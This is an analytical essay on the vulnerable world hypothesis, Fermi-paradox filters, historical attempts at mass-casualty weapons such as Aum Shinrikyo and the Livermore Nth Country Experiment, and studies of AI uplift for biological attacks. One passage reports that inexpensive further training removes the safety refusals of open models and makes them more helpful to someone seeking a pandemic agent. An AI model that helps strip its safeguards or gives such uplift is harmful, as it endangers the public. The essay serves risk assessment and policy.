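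In Sotos's model, civilisations that survive by luck keep facing the same risk. Half of all civilisations survive one median lifetime, a quarter survive two, and only about one in 10²⁴ survives 80. Since the observable universe has roughly 10²² stars, we should expect no survivors after that long, even if every star had once had a civilisation.

Eighty medians is about 3,100 years if the median is 39 years, and about 310,000 years if it is 3,900. In that time a civilisation might settle other star systems, where an attacker on the home planet could not reach everyone. Sotos assumes that advanced biotechnology comes before vigorous colonisation, but his filter works only if the gap between them is thousands of years. Hanson thinks that small self-reproducing spacecraft may be possible within a few centuries. If a civilisation needs 300 years to establish settlements, about one in 220 will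 survive that long with the 39-year median, and 95 per cent will with the 3,900-year median. Neither median produces a Great Filter unless very few civilisations ever reach our stage.

The filter also requires civilisations to have very similar hazard rates. Suppose 999 civilisations in every 1,000 have a median survival time of 39 years, while the remaining one has a hazard rate a hundred times lower. After 3,100 years, almost none of the first group survive, but more than half of the second group do. About one civilisation in 1,700 would therefore survive, compared with one in 10²⁴ if all had the 39-year median. A few civilisations whose hazard fell over time would have a similar effect.

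Short lifetimes could more easily explain why radio telescopes have detected no signals from other civilisations. In the Drake equation, the number of detectable civilisations at any moment is the rate at which they appear multiplied by L, the average time for which they send out signals. If a civilisation appeared in our galaxy every 1,000 years and lasted 56 years on average, there would usually be nobody else to hear. But Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Case for Technosignatures* that a few very long-lived civilisations may determine L. If one in 1,000 lasted ten million years, L would be about 10,000 years, and we should expect about ten civilisations at any one time.

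### Cooper's omnicidal individual

The mathematician Cooper (2013), in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, had already proposed a similar solution. He argues that every community of organisms that reaches its space-faring age will almost immediately use its rocket-building computers to work out its own genetic chemistry. It will then destroy itself when some individual uses this knowledge to design a pathogen that kills everyone. This is about as direct a claim as anyone has made that the ability of small actors to cause mass harm is a black ball.

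The numbers are less convincing. In Sotos's summary, the inputs to Cooper's model imply about a thousand pathogen releases a year, yet the mean survival time is 8,000 years. If every release ended civilisation, the mean would be about nine hours. The figures agree only if about one release in eight million ends civilisation, which is hard to reconcile with a pathogen that is supposed to kill everyone.

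Even if correct, a mean survival time of 8,000 years would make a poor filter. With a constant hazard, 96 per cent of civilisations would still exist 300 years after the danger began, and it would take about 166,000 years for only one in a billion to remain. Cooper also discusses ways to prevent bioterrorism among humans, particularly in the short term, so he presumably doesn't think our own destruction is inevitable.

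### Is the filter behind us?

We could learn little about dangerous technologies from the silence if the improbable step came earlier. Bostrom thinks the origin of life and the evolution of complex cells are both good candidates. Complex cells appeared about 1.8 billion years after simple ones and seem to have evolved only once.

Hanson finds some support for this in the timing of evolution, using another model with constant rates. In one example, a person has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, with expected times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. They almost always fail, but when they succeed, the last three locks each take between 0.20 and 0.24 hours on average, even though the fifth is a hundred times harder than the third. The fossil record shows about five roughly equal periods between major changes, as one would expect if several of the steps were very hard. The match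 is loose, and Hanson notes that some of the changes coincided with events such as the rise of oxygen in the atmosphere, which may have set the timing instead.

There may be no Fermi paradox to explain. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) discusses work by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, who replace single best guesses about how often life and intelligence arise with ranges of possible values. Suppose there is an even chance that the galaxy has produced 1,000 civilisations and an even chance that it has produced only ours. The average is about 500, which makes it seem strange that we see no others, but there is still a 50% chance that we are alone without any catastrophe having destroyed the rest. For example, life elsewhere might get stuck with a genetic system too limited to evolve anything complex.

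Direct evidence of self-destruction would be more informative than the absence of alien signals. Stevens and colleagues worked out what traces of a dead civilisation a telescope might detect. If a plague killed every member of a species as numerous as ours, the decaying bodies would add methane and ethane to the planet's atmosphere, but these gases would fade within about a year. If the plague killed all animals, the gases might be detectable for years. Astronomers would still need to look at the right planet during this short period, so their failure to find such traces so far is not evidence against self-destruction.

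### Civilisations that recover

Sotos's model stops at the first catastrophe, but people may survive it and start again. Bostrom calls a collapse that delays a civilisation by a thousand years a "sneeze" on the galaxy's timescale. A species on a much older planet could have collapsed a thousand times and still reached us hundreds of millions of years ago. Each collapse might meet the threshold for devastation in his vulnerable world hypothesis, so a technology could be a black ball in that sense without being a Great Filter.

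Wright and colleagues similarly argue that catastrophes short of extinction reduce the share of time that a planet has advanced technology, without limiting the overall period in which it can have it. Survivors may keep much of their knowledge and infrastructure, especially if some live in refuges prepared in advance. Human societies have often become less technological for a while and recovered when conditions improved. Even if everything were lost, people could in principle develop it again.

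Some of their other arguments for long lifetimes are less relevant here because they don't require the original civilisation to survive. Solar collectors on an airless moon might remain detectable for hundreds of millions of years, even if their builders had died out. They also suggest that another technological species might evolve on Earth if humans died out, which could lengthen the planet's technological history.

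A civilisation that recovers from a collapse can try again, though each attempt may be as dangerous as the last. At the same hazard rate of 1.8 per cent, the chance of lasting 300 years without a collapse is 0.45 per cent on the first attempt. If lasting that long makes a civilisation safe, and survivors rebuild after every collapse that isn't final, its chance of ever becoming safe is about 4 per cent when one collapse in ten is final and 82 per cent when only one in a thousand is.

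No one knows how often a collapse would be final, and the odds could change from one collapse to the next. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier civilisation may have used up the resources that were easiest to reach, which would make each recovery harder than the one before. But survivors who knew what had destroyed their ancestors might be more careful when they reached the same stage again.

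## How many people could and would cause mass harm

Sotos had to use the number of published geneticists as a stand-in for the number of people able to end civilisation, and he could only guess at the chance that any of them would do it. Bostrom's figure of one attacker per million people is no better supported. Some direct evidence on both questions comes from an American experiment in bomb design, two terrorist organisations, a few surveys, and recent trials in which people without expertise planned or practised dangerous work with help from artificial intelligence (AI).

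### Designing a bomb from the library

In spring 1964, the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California asked two young physicists to design a nuclear weapon without secret information. Analysts worried about the "Nth country problem", the prospect that more and more states would follow the four that already had the bomb. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, and the National Security Archive (2025) has published declassified records of it.

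David Dobson and David Pipkorn had only recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could read anything in the open literature and get help with unclassified computing, but they could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give them a hint. They chose the harder of two basic designs, partly because they found it more appealing. Two reviewers remarked that a government might care less about a problem's appeal and more about quick results.

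The work took about three person-years and produced a design detailed enough for a machine shop to follow. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at Livermore, told the designers that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang". It would have been roughly as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

In Bostrom's "moderately easy nukes" scenario, five people need a year to make a much weaker weapon. The Livermore physicists spent less than five person-years, but they only had to produce a design. They assumed that their imaginary country had explosives plants, workshops and plutonium. An appendix to their report put the cost of a plutonium facility at about $60 million (roughly $600 million in today's money), and the running costs at $10 million a year, including wages for several hundred people. Nobody built the bomb, so the claim that it would have worked rests on weapons experts' judgement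 of the design.

Frank did not think just any three physicists could have done it, because these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the Manhattan Project's scientists did not, and they had two decades of later publications to read. Frank argued that even stolen blueprints would pass on only some basic facts. Much of the rest is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by working alongside others who already have it.

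The experiment suggests that by 1967 a few thousand people could have designed a crude bomb, assuming other good physicists would have done about as well. Far fewer could have built one, because access depends on the scarcest ingredient, which for nuclear weapons has been fissile material. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, adds that warnings from the bomb designer Ted Taylor prompted at least two people to work out plausible homemade designs. As far as he knows, nobody built them, perhaps because the material was still unobtainable. The easy nukes scenario removes this barrier, so we can learn little from it about how many people could make a real nuclear weapon.

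Selden later said that a terrorist group could succeed if its members were "really technically savvy and have a lot of resources". But germs and poisons do not require a reactor, so they are a better test of what a determined group can do without a state's help.

### Aum Shinrikyo's failures

Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, at first predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could avert. Later he taught that only they would survive it, and eventually that they should bring it about. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts the turning point in 1990, when the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. His account draws on *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a report for which Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members.

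Aum Shinrikyo had money, property, trained scientists and years to work. The cult tried to make two biological weapons, botulinum toxin and anthrax, and failed with both. Danzig and his colleagues estimate that it produced 450 tonnes of what its members hoped was botulinum toxin. Mice that received it stayed healthy, and so did a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned. Aum still sprayed it from trucks near two American naval bases, an airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace, and apparently nobody fell ill or even noticed. Its anthrax came from a harmless vaccine strain. When members sprayed it from a rooftop, neighbours complained about the smell. The police took samples but did not test them until years later.

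Bleek thinks the biological programme had more than enough reasons to fail. The cult probably never obtained a dangerous strain of either organism. Even with one, it would have struggled to grow the bacteria, spread them effectively and avoid infecting its own members. The head of the programme had studied viruses, not bacteria. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Danzig's explanation that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe.

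Aum had more success with chemical weapons. It made sarin, a nerve agent, and released it in Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill. Nielsen quotes a historian who says the police found enough sarin in the cult's possession to kill more than four million people, which is more than 200,000 times the number the attacks killed. Estimates of how many people a weapon "could" kill usually assume near-perfect delivery, so they are a poor guide to the average number of deaths per attack.

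The cult's beliefs also made it less competent. Leaders of the weapons programmes exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, and some members spent time on earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* argues that a paranoid, fantasy-prone group is bad at the sober judgement such work requires. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* also blames fantastical thinking, along with ideological constraints and capricious leadership. If people who want to bring about an apocalypse usually have these handicaps, the share of attackers who succeed will be much lower than the share of ordinary scientists who could.

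Aum's failures are some comfort, but Bleek thinks they owed as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and another group might bungle less. Aum also kept trying, and Fox News' *Study* quotes Danzig and his colleagues as concluding that the cult "found paths" to weapons of mass destruction through trial and error, and that other terrorists probably will too. At the report's launch, Danzig compared the danger from cults to Russian roulette, where most of the chambers are empty.

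A single unusual cult is a small sample. Bleek knew of only one other case in which anybody outside a state had tried to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon: the anthrax letters that somebody posted to American politicians and journalists in 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory, who killed himself before he could stand trial. If that is right, he had the skill and materials that Aum lacked, but he killed far fewer people than a competent attempt at mass murder might have. Few people have both been able to cause a biological disaster and seriously tried to, although the record may omit secret attempts that failed.

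### Al-Qaeda and the choice of weapon

Al-Qaeda also wanted nuclear and biological weapons, but it looked for outside suppliers of nuclear material, whereas Aum hoped to mine uranium on land it had bought in Australia. Aum was fascinated by the weapons themselves and kept working on them despite repeated failures. Al-Qaeda saw them as one option among several, and when they proved too difficult, it used methods it knew would work. On 11 September 2001, it killed nearly 3,000 people with hijacked aircraft, about 150 times as many as Aum's two sarin attacks.

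Al-Qaeda's choice of weapon suggests that how many people want to use a technology depends partly on how difficult it is to use. A practical group that doesn't pursue nuclear weapons while they are almost unobtainable might adopt them at once if they became easy to make. Counting the groups that now pursue them would therefore underestimate how many would use them in that case.

A weapon can also become so destructive that fewer people want to use it. An extortionist can profit from threatening a city, and a nationalist may want to destroy an enemy's capital. A plague that kills billions would kill the extortionist's customers and the nationalist's own people. People who understood this would release it only if they wanted that result, didn't care about it, or believed their side would be spared. Bostrom's apocalyptic residual includes people with all these motives, but fewer of them would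 want to use the pathogen than the bomb. This only partly offsets the smaller number of attackers that the pathogen requires, because some people would misjudge what they were releasing.

### Who wants everyone dead?

In *Who Would Destroy the World?*, Émile Torres (2018) looks for people who would destroy humanity if they could. Torres's candidates include believers in a violent apocalypse, radical environmentalists who think the planet would be better off without people, and people who conclude that ending all life is the only way to end suffering. They also include lone killers, some of whom wrote before their attacks that they wanted everyone to die. These examples show that such motives exist, but not how common they are. Many of these people only wrote about destruction, and those who killed chose targets much smaller than humanity.

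Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman (2023), two scholars of terrorism, are more reassuring in *Existential Terrorism*. They find that several violent groups have taken an interest in harming humanity on this scale, but that these groups' ambitions have far exceeded their abilities. They consider whether terrorists could kill everyone directly, sabotage people's defences against some other catastrophe, or damage the systems on which societies rely. They judge the chance that terrorism will cause an existential catastrophe to be extremely low in the near and medium term. Their judgement assumes roughly present technology, though, and it concerns a much worse outcome than the death of 15 per cent of humanity.

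Nielsen thinks the wish to end the world is more common than most people assume. In his reading of the history, the individuals and groups involved have often been seriously mentally ill and rarely very competent. Some intended to die themselves, while others expected to be among a small elect who would survive and build a better world. Aum is the only example he discusses at length.

Surveys seem to offer a way to count people who would cause mass harm. In *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, the political scientists Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023) studied why people spread hostile rumours online. They measured what they call the need for chaos by asking people how far they agreed with statements such as that society should be burned to the ground, and found that agreement was far from rare.

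Agreeing with such a statement does not make someone a member of the apocalyptic residual. If one adult in ten agreed, that would be 100,000 times Bostrom's figure of one in a million, and ordinary life would be impossible if even a small fraction of them acted on it. Agreeing takes no effort, and people often say "burn it down" to express anger at politicians. Someone can want institutions to collapse without wanting to kill anyone. Wanting an outcome is also very different from working for years to bring it about at the risk of prison or death. Even in Aum, which preached an apocalypse, only about a dozen of the 10,000 members personally carried out the crimes.

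Surveys are also badly suited to finding anything this rare. If one person in a million has a trait, a poll of 10,000 people would include an average of 0.01 people with it. If one respondent in a hundred falsely reported the trait, carelessly or as a joke, there would be 100 false cases. Even if everyone answered honestly and nobody had the trait, we could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about one person in 3,300 had it in the wider population. To lower that limit to one in a million, researchers would need to question about three million people and find nobody with the trait. People planning a massacre would also have good reason to lie.

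### One person in a million

Bostrom cites no study for his figure of more than one person in a million. In a note, he compares potential bombers to malicious hackers. Some hackers have cut off public services in whole cities for ransom, while others act from ideology or curiosity. He thinks the same psychological and social factors may apply to both groups, though he says far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon than to attack a computer network. The comparison supports the variety of motives he describes, but not any particular number.

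Aum gives a very rough check. Japan had about 125 million people in 1995, so a dozen active perpetrators would be about one in ten million. This figure could be too low, because other people in Japan may have had similar wishes but no means of acting on them, or too high for a typical country, because Aum is famous for being exceptional. The dozen were also not independent cases, since they had the same leader and being implicated in earlier crimes made it hard for them to leave.

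The figure also needs a time period. Someone may be willing to destroy a city only during one terrible month of his life. If one person in a million is willing at a given moment, many more will be willing at some point over a decade.

Bostrom's figure therefore has no direct empirical support, though nothing in the evidence rules it out. How much this matters depends on the weapon. In a world of 8.2 billion people, one willing person in a million would mean 8,200 attackers, one in ten million would mean 820, and one in a hundred million would mean 82. Bostrom's easy nukes scenario requires hundreds of ruined cities, so one in ten million would still be enough if a good share of the attackers succeeded, but one in a hundred million would not. With a pathogen that could kill billions in one release, even 82 willing people would be too many if they all had access to it and knew how to use it.

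### Nielsen on superintelligence

Much of the protection so far has come from how few people have had the motive, the skill and the materials to cause mass harm. Nielsen argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning machines that outperform people at virtually every intellectual task and can also act in the physical world, could make the skill much more common. He thinks the power ASI would give its users, even if it did exactly as it was told, is a more basic danger than its escape from human control, which many discussions of ASI focus on.

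Nielsen imagines a member of a cult like Aum asking an ASI to help design and release a virus that could cause a deadly pandemic. He accepts that developers have had some success in training their systems to refuse such requests, but he expects this to break down because a deep understanding of nature is useful for both good and harm. The same quantum mechanics that led to modern electronics and much of molecular biology also led to nuclear weapons. People will want systems that find out the truth about the world, and armies, open-source developers and others will disagree with companies about which truths are too dangerous to reveal. The limits on a safe system are also less clear than the goal of understanding reality as deeply as possible, because they depend on a social consensus that keeps changing.

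Existing safeguards are also easy to remove from models that anyone can download. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an open model far more helpful to somebody seeking a pandemic agent. Nielsen concludes that making individual systems refuse dangerous requests isn't enough. He thinks such work may even increase the danger, because it speeds progress towards more powerful systems.

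Nielsen concedes that nobody knows whether the virus is possible, but he points out that viruses with each of the dangerous properties already exist and that biologists are getting better at combining them. Others object that an AI system can only repeat what is already in the scientific literature. He answers that much of what outstanding scientists do is combine knowledge from the literature. He agrees with the objection that he is really worried about scientific ingenuity in general. The vulnerable world hypothesis is a claim about nature and technology, and ASI matters because it might uncover in a few years what would otherwise take centuries to discover, or might never be discovered.

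A harder objection is that few people might have access to an ASI. If running one took an enormous amount of computing power, only a few governments and companies could do so, at least at first. They could refuse to serve the cultist, and a copy without safeguards would be no use to someone who could not run it. Nielsen expects such systems to spread unless individuals are "denied access to the fruits of these systems". If access stayed narrow, the danger would come from whoever controlled the systems. Nielsen thinks this is also serious, because many people want to dominate others even though few want to destroy the world. But a danger from a few powerful actors with a common motive would be a Type-2a vulnerability, like a safe first strike, and not the kind that easy nukes illustrate.

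The argument also assumes that would-be attackers are held back by a lack of intellectual help. The Livermore physicists understood all they needed to but had no plutonium. Aum had money and materials but lacked practical skill. A machine that could do the laboratory work would overcome Aum's problem, and Nielsen includes such abilities in his definition of ASI. Systems that only give advice might help much less.

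### Trials with novices

Researchers have begun to measure how much that advice helps. They use "uplift" to mean how much better people do with AI than with other public sources, such as a search engine. In an early RAND Corporation trial, which used models from the summer of 2023, 15 teams planned biological attacks. Teams with AI did not write significantly more viable plans than teams with only the internet, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). However, the sample was small, and the teams only wrote plans.

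For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work in a real laboratory. The study ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to ask for. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use leading large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

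Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded that the trial could give only a very rough estimate of how LLMs affected completion. The results are compatible with LLMs cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

Some results suggested a benefit. People with LLMs had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, the researchers chose to pool all the tasks in one analysis. They estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the 95 per cent interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect. Multiplying the 1.4 across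 several tasks, as if success at each were independent, would overstate the estimated benefit, because the same statistical model gave only a 1.3-fold improvement for the whole core sequence.

The LLMs often gave wrong answers when participants needed specific genetic material, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. During the study, the people without LLMs became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them, while those who had LLMs became less convinced.

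The success rate without AI may be just as important for estimating how many people could do this. Five beginners out of 76 completed the core tasks using ordinary websites and videos. They had a fully equipped laboratory, no need for secrecy and a harmless virus to make, so they were a long way from being able to cause a pandemic. But the practical skill that Aum lacked was not entirely out of reach for a determined beginner with eight weeks to learn.

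The effect of a 1.4-fold improvement depends on the risk without it. Suppose a single successful attack would devastate civilisation. If we expected one success without AI, the chance of at least one would be 63 per cent, and 1.4 times as many expected successes would raise it to about 75 per cent. If we expected only 0.001 successes, the chance would rise from 0.10 to 0.14 per cent. The extra help would not determine whether the technology was a black ball in either case.

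Novices have gained more from AI on tasks that they can do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) reports that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study used eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity and gave participants up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with LLMs did better than experts on three of the four sets where the two could be compared. LLMs working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of the LLMs.

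These results are compatible with the laboratory trial, because an LLM can work out an answer at a computer almost by itself, but a person still has to do the physical work in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, likewise calls the evidence mixed and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. It also reports that current frontier models can accurately guide someone through reconstructing a known virus, but this doesn't show that a novice could follow the guidance successfully. Hong's participants used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may well help more.

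Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon at the time, ran a much larger trial of attack planning that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For most of these fields, they recruited people who had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. Some planned an attack with the model, some without it, and some first without it and then with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Plans made with the model sometimes scored as high for instruction as an expert's would. But the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive contamination. They excluded trained specialists, so the trial did not test how much the model would help the people most likely to succeed.

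### Developers' thresholds

AI companies use evidence of this kind to decide how to release their models. Anthropic has one threshold, CB-1, for chemical or biological weapons of kinds that already exist, and another, CB-2, for novel ones. In September 2026 it found that its model Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Thresholds like these concern how much a model could help someone make or use a weapon. Gupta and colleagues reviewed several companies' safety frameworks and found that the companies largely assess whether a non-expert could reliably produce and deploy a weapon with the model's help, and whether that help goes well beyond what public sources offer. In the threshold formula for direct deaths, these assessments are relevant to the share of people with access and the share of attackers who succeed. They don't measure how many people would want to attack, and they provide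 little information about how many people each attack would kill.

For their own trial, Gupta and colleagues also set a far lower threshold than Bostrom's 1.23 billion deaths. They counted a weapon as consequential if it could cause 100 casualties, which can include the injured. An attack that killed 100 people would be terrible, so a company would have good reason to act long before a model could help anyone approach Bostrom's number. Finding that a model makes a 100-casualty attack easier would show that small groups could do more harm, but civilisation has survived many worse attacks.

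CB-2 is more relevant to Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario, because a pathogen that kills billions from a single release would presumably have to be new. But most novel weapons would kill far fewer people. A model could reach CB-2 by helping with a new agent that killed thousands, if the agent was serious enough to count, without endangering civilisation. Claude Opus 5.5 was found not to have reached CB-2, but experts might still be able to make a civilisation-ending pathogen with other tools or with none.

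In Sotos's model, if 180,000 people could end civilisation and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in any year, the median survival time would be 3,900 years. An AI model that made ten times as many people able to do it would cut that to 390 years. But this assumes that a pathogen could end civilisation. If none could, the number of people able to release one is zero, and multiplying it by ten makes no difference.

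## Whether a society could respond in time

The danger depends on more than how many people could and would attack, because governments would try to stop them and everyone else would try to stay out of danger. Bostrom traces how one possible response might unfold in an imagined world where nuclear weapons are easy to make.

### After the discovery

In Bostrom's imagined world, Szilard at first does what he did in real history. He asks other physicists not to publish, then recruits Albert Einstein, and the two write to President Roosevelt. The real American government responded by building the bomb as fast as it could. Bostrom supposes that the imagined government bans nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories.

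The government could not explain the ban without giving away the secret. It would have to close university physics departments, and the physicists who lost their jobs would wonder why. Some would work it out, and some of those would tell colleagues to show that they knew. An opponent of the ban might publish the secret on principle. Bostrom recalls that in the late 1970s an American magazine, *The Progressive*, published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. The article's author thought secrecy shielded the nuclear establishment. Even if no American talked, physicists abroad would make the same discovery.

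Governments might then try to remove the materials, focusing on glass and batteries because civilisation can hardly do without metal. But broken glass would remain for years, and people would hide batteries from the police. Bostrom thinks such measures would have enough political support only after bombs had destroyed a few cities, and by then the method would be widely known. More attacks would follow, people would abandon the cities, and the police might execute anyone they caught with forbidden materials.

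This is the "optimistic" scenario, because a government survives to enforce the rules. In the pessimistic one, law and order collapse and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

In the optimistic scenario, Bostrom imagines "continuous digital monitoring" in a society that no longer uses electricity, except perhaps in a few guarded depots. He does not mention that every camera or microphone in a private home would need a power source, so a government would struggle to monitor everyone electronically while also taking away everyone's batteries.

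Either way, the response comes too late, since giving up electricity would probably be devastating in itself.

### Where the destruction stops

In the pessimistic branch, the attackers depend on the society they are destroying, so the collapse limits itself and people would probably survive it.

But the destruction might not stop until very late. Volta made the first battery in 1800, when about a billion people were alive. If society fell back to the technology of that time and could support no more people than it did then, about seven in eight of today's 8.2 billion would die. Survivors might do better, since they would know about germs and have modern crops. Even if they could support five billion, 39 per cent of humanity would die, more than twice the 15 per cent that counts as devastation.

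A pathogen is different because, once released, it doesn't need a working economy to spread. It may die out as hosts become scarce, but it would not slow down if the laboratory that made it were destroyed.

### Responses short of total surveillance

Most responses mainly lower one of the four quantities that determine direct deaths: access, motive, success or harm per attack.

| Response | What it mainly lowers | If the materials are everywhere | If one success is enough |
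|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding information | Access | Works until somebody leaks or rediscovers the method | Has the same weakness |
| Restricting materials | Access | Fails | Works only if no attacker can get them |
| Deterrence | Motive | Still works on people who fear punishment | Fails if one capable attacker does not |
| Protective technology | Success or harm | Can work, if a defence is possible | Has to be in place before the first attack |
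| Dispersing the population | Harm | Can work against bombs | Does little against a disease that spreads |
| Preventive policing | Success | Can work, but the police have to watch everyone | Has to be almost perfect |
| Global governance | Any of the four, by making every state act | Can work | May fail if one state refuses |

How well a response has to work depends heavily on the weapon. Suppose there are 8,200 attackers, one for every million people, and all would succeed if nobody stopped them. If each could destroy a city, stopping 99 per cent of them would leave 82 cities ruined, which would be horrifying but probably survivable. If each had a pathogen that could kill billions, one release would be as bad as 82. To bring the chance of even one release down to 5 per cent, a society would have to cut each attacker's chance of success to about one in 164,000.

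Bostrom regards censorship as a stopgap. Szilard persuaded some physicists to keep quiet about fission before the war, but others wanted to see their work in print or thought openness was sacred. More recently, a debate about whether to publish certain bird flu research may have drawn more attention to the results than publication would have. Bostrom notes that this record is biased, because we don't hear about the secrets that scientists keep.

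Restricting materials has worked much better for real nuclear weapons, and could work for some biological threats. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that such rules often restrain the wrong people. A ban on enriching uranium with lasers would stop companies that wanted cheap reactor fuel, but not North Korea. This objection applies less to lone attackers, who usually have to buy their supplies, though in the world of easy nukes they would already have everything they need.

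The threat of punishment would deter people who only wanted to see what would happen, and some extortionists. But Bostrom's figure of one person in a million already excludes anyone who could be deterred this way, so the 8,200 attackers are all people whom punishment would not deter.

Dispersing the population would limit deaths, at least from bombs. If everyone lived in settlements of 10,000 people, and each bomb destroyed one settlement, 8,200 attacks would kill 82 million people, or 1 per cent of humanity. But this would require 820,000 settlements. If they were spread evenly over roughly 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, they would be about 11 kilometres apart, and a very large hydrogen bomb might hit several. The world would also lose most of what its cities produce.

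### Can defences arrive first?

The essay treats protective technology, which it calls an "antidote", as the most promising response. Cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems could defeat a man-made plague without any surveillance. For easily made nuclear weapons, the essay suggests blast-resistant buildings, or vehicles that run on the same cheap nuclear energy and let people live further apart.

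It also argues that faster progress makes people safer. Suppose somebody will discover a dangerous technology in 20 years and its antidote in 50, with a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe in each year between. Civilisation would have a 55 per cent chance of surviving those 30 years. If all research went twice as fast, the gap would shrink to 15 years and the chance of survival would rise to 74 per cent.

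Faster research helps only if an antidote exists. The essay argues that one almost certainly does for every black ball, because harmless inventions vastly outnumber dangerous ones and because it assumes that a technologically mature civilisation would be safe. But a million useful inventions might include nothing that stops a nuclear explosion. Faster research would also bring the danger forward by ten years, while parliaments and treaty negotiations would probably move no faster. Even after a vaccine is discovered, somebody has to make and distribute billions of doses, whereas an attacker may need to use a weapon only once.

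*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) describes "dominant" recipes for ruin, which are extremely difficult to defend against in any circumstances. Nielsen's example is a cheap way to create a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he finds logically possible but implausible. The only protection would probably be to suppress the research leading to it.

A defence against one weapon may not work against another. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a world where many people have access to advanced AI, and concludes that defensive technology would have to block every kind of weapon of mass destruction. Mutual assured destruction would not protect such a world.

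### Watching everyone

Bostrom concludes that a general defence against weapons anyone can make would require the police to intercept people as soon as they began preparing an attack. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck that continuously sends video and sound to computers. AI software looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of how else people could use such a system.

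He calculates that if the cost fell to about US$140 per person per year, the whole world could be under surveillance for less than 1 per cent of its GDP. For 8.2 billion people, that comes to about $1.15 trillion a year. He doesn't claim that anyone could build the system for that now, but he thinks it might save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that AI has dramatically reduced the money and labour that mass surveillance requires.

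Bostrom says that whether surveillance would work depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether observers can tell them apart from innocent behaviour. All three would make easy nukes hard to stop. Anyone who puts batteries in a torch brings glass, metal and a source of current together, and the freedom tag itself would probably contain all of them. The software might recognise the arrangement in time for the police to arrive if making the bomb took an afternoon, but they would probably be too late if it took five minutes.

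A government without universal surveillance might lock up suspects before they act. Bostrom imagines a government imprisoning anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, had more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He expects that once a few cities had been destroyed, the public would accept imprisoning 100 innocent people for every real plotter.

Even that ratio would be hard to achieve. If one person in a million is a plotter, a test that caught all of them and wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 would send 820,000 innocent people to prison along with the 8,200 plotters. If the test wrongly flagged one in 100, 82 million innocent people would go to prison, or 10,000 for every plotter. Any plotter who showed no warning signs would still be free. Bostrom mentions milder versions, such as keeping suspects away from dangerous equipment or making only people on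 a long list wear the tags. These would harm innocent people less but would miss the same plotters.

### How much warning would there be?

A system like the Panopticon would take many years to build, but Bostrom thinks there could be only hours or days of warning. For example, a laboratory might publish a paper, and a blogger might explain the next day how anybody could use it for mass killing.

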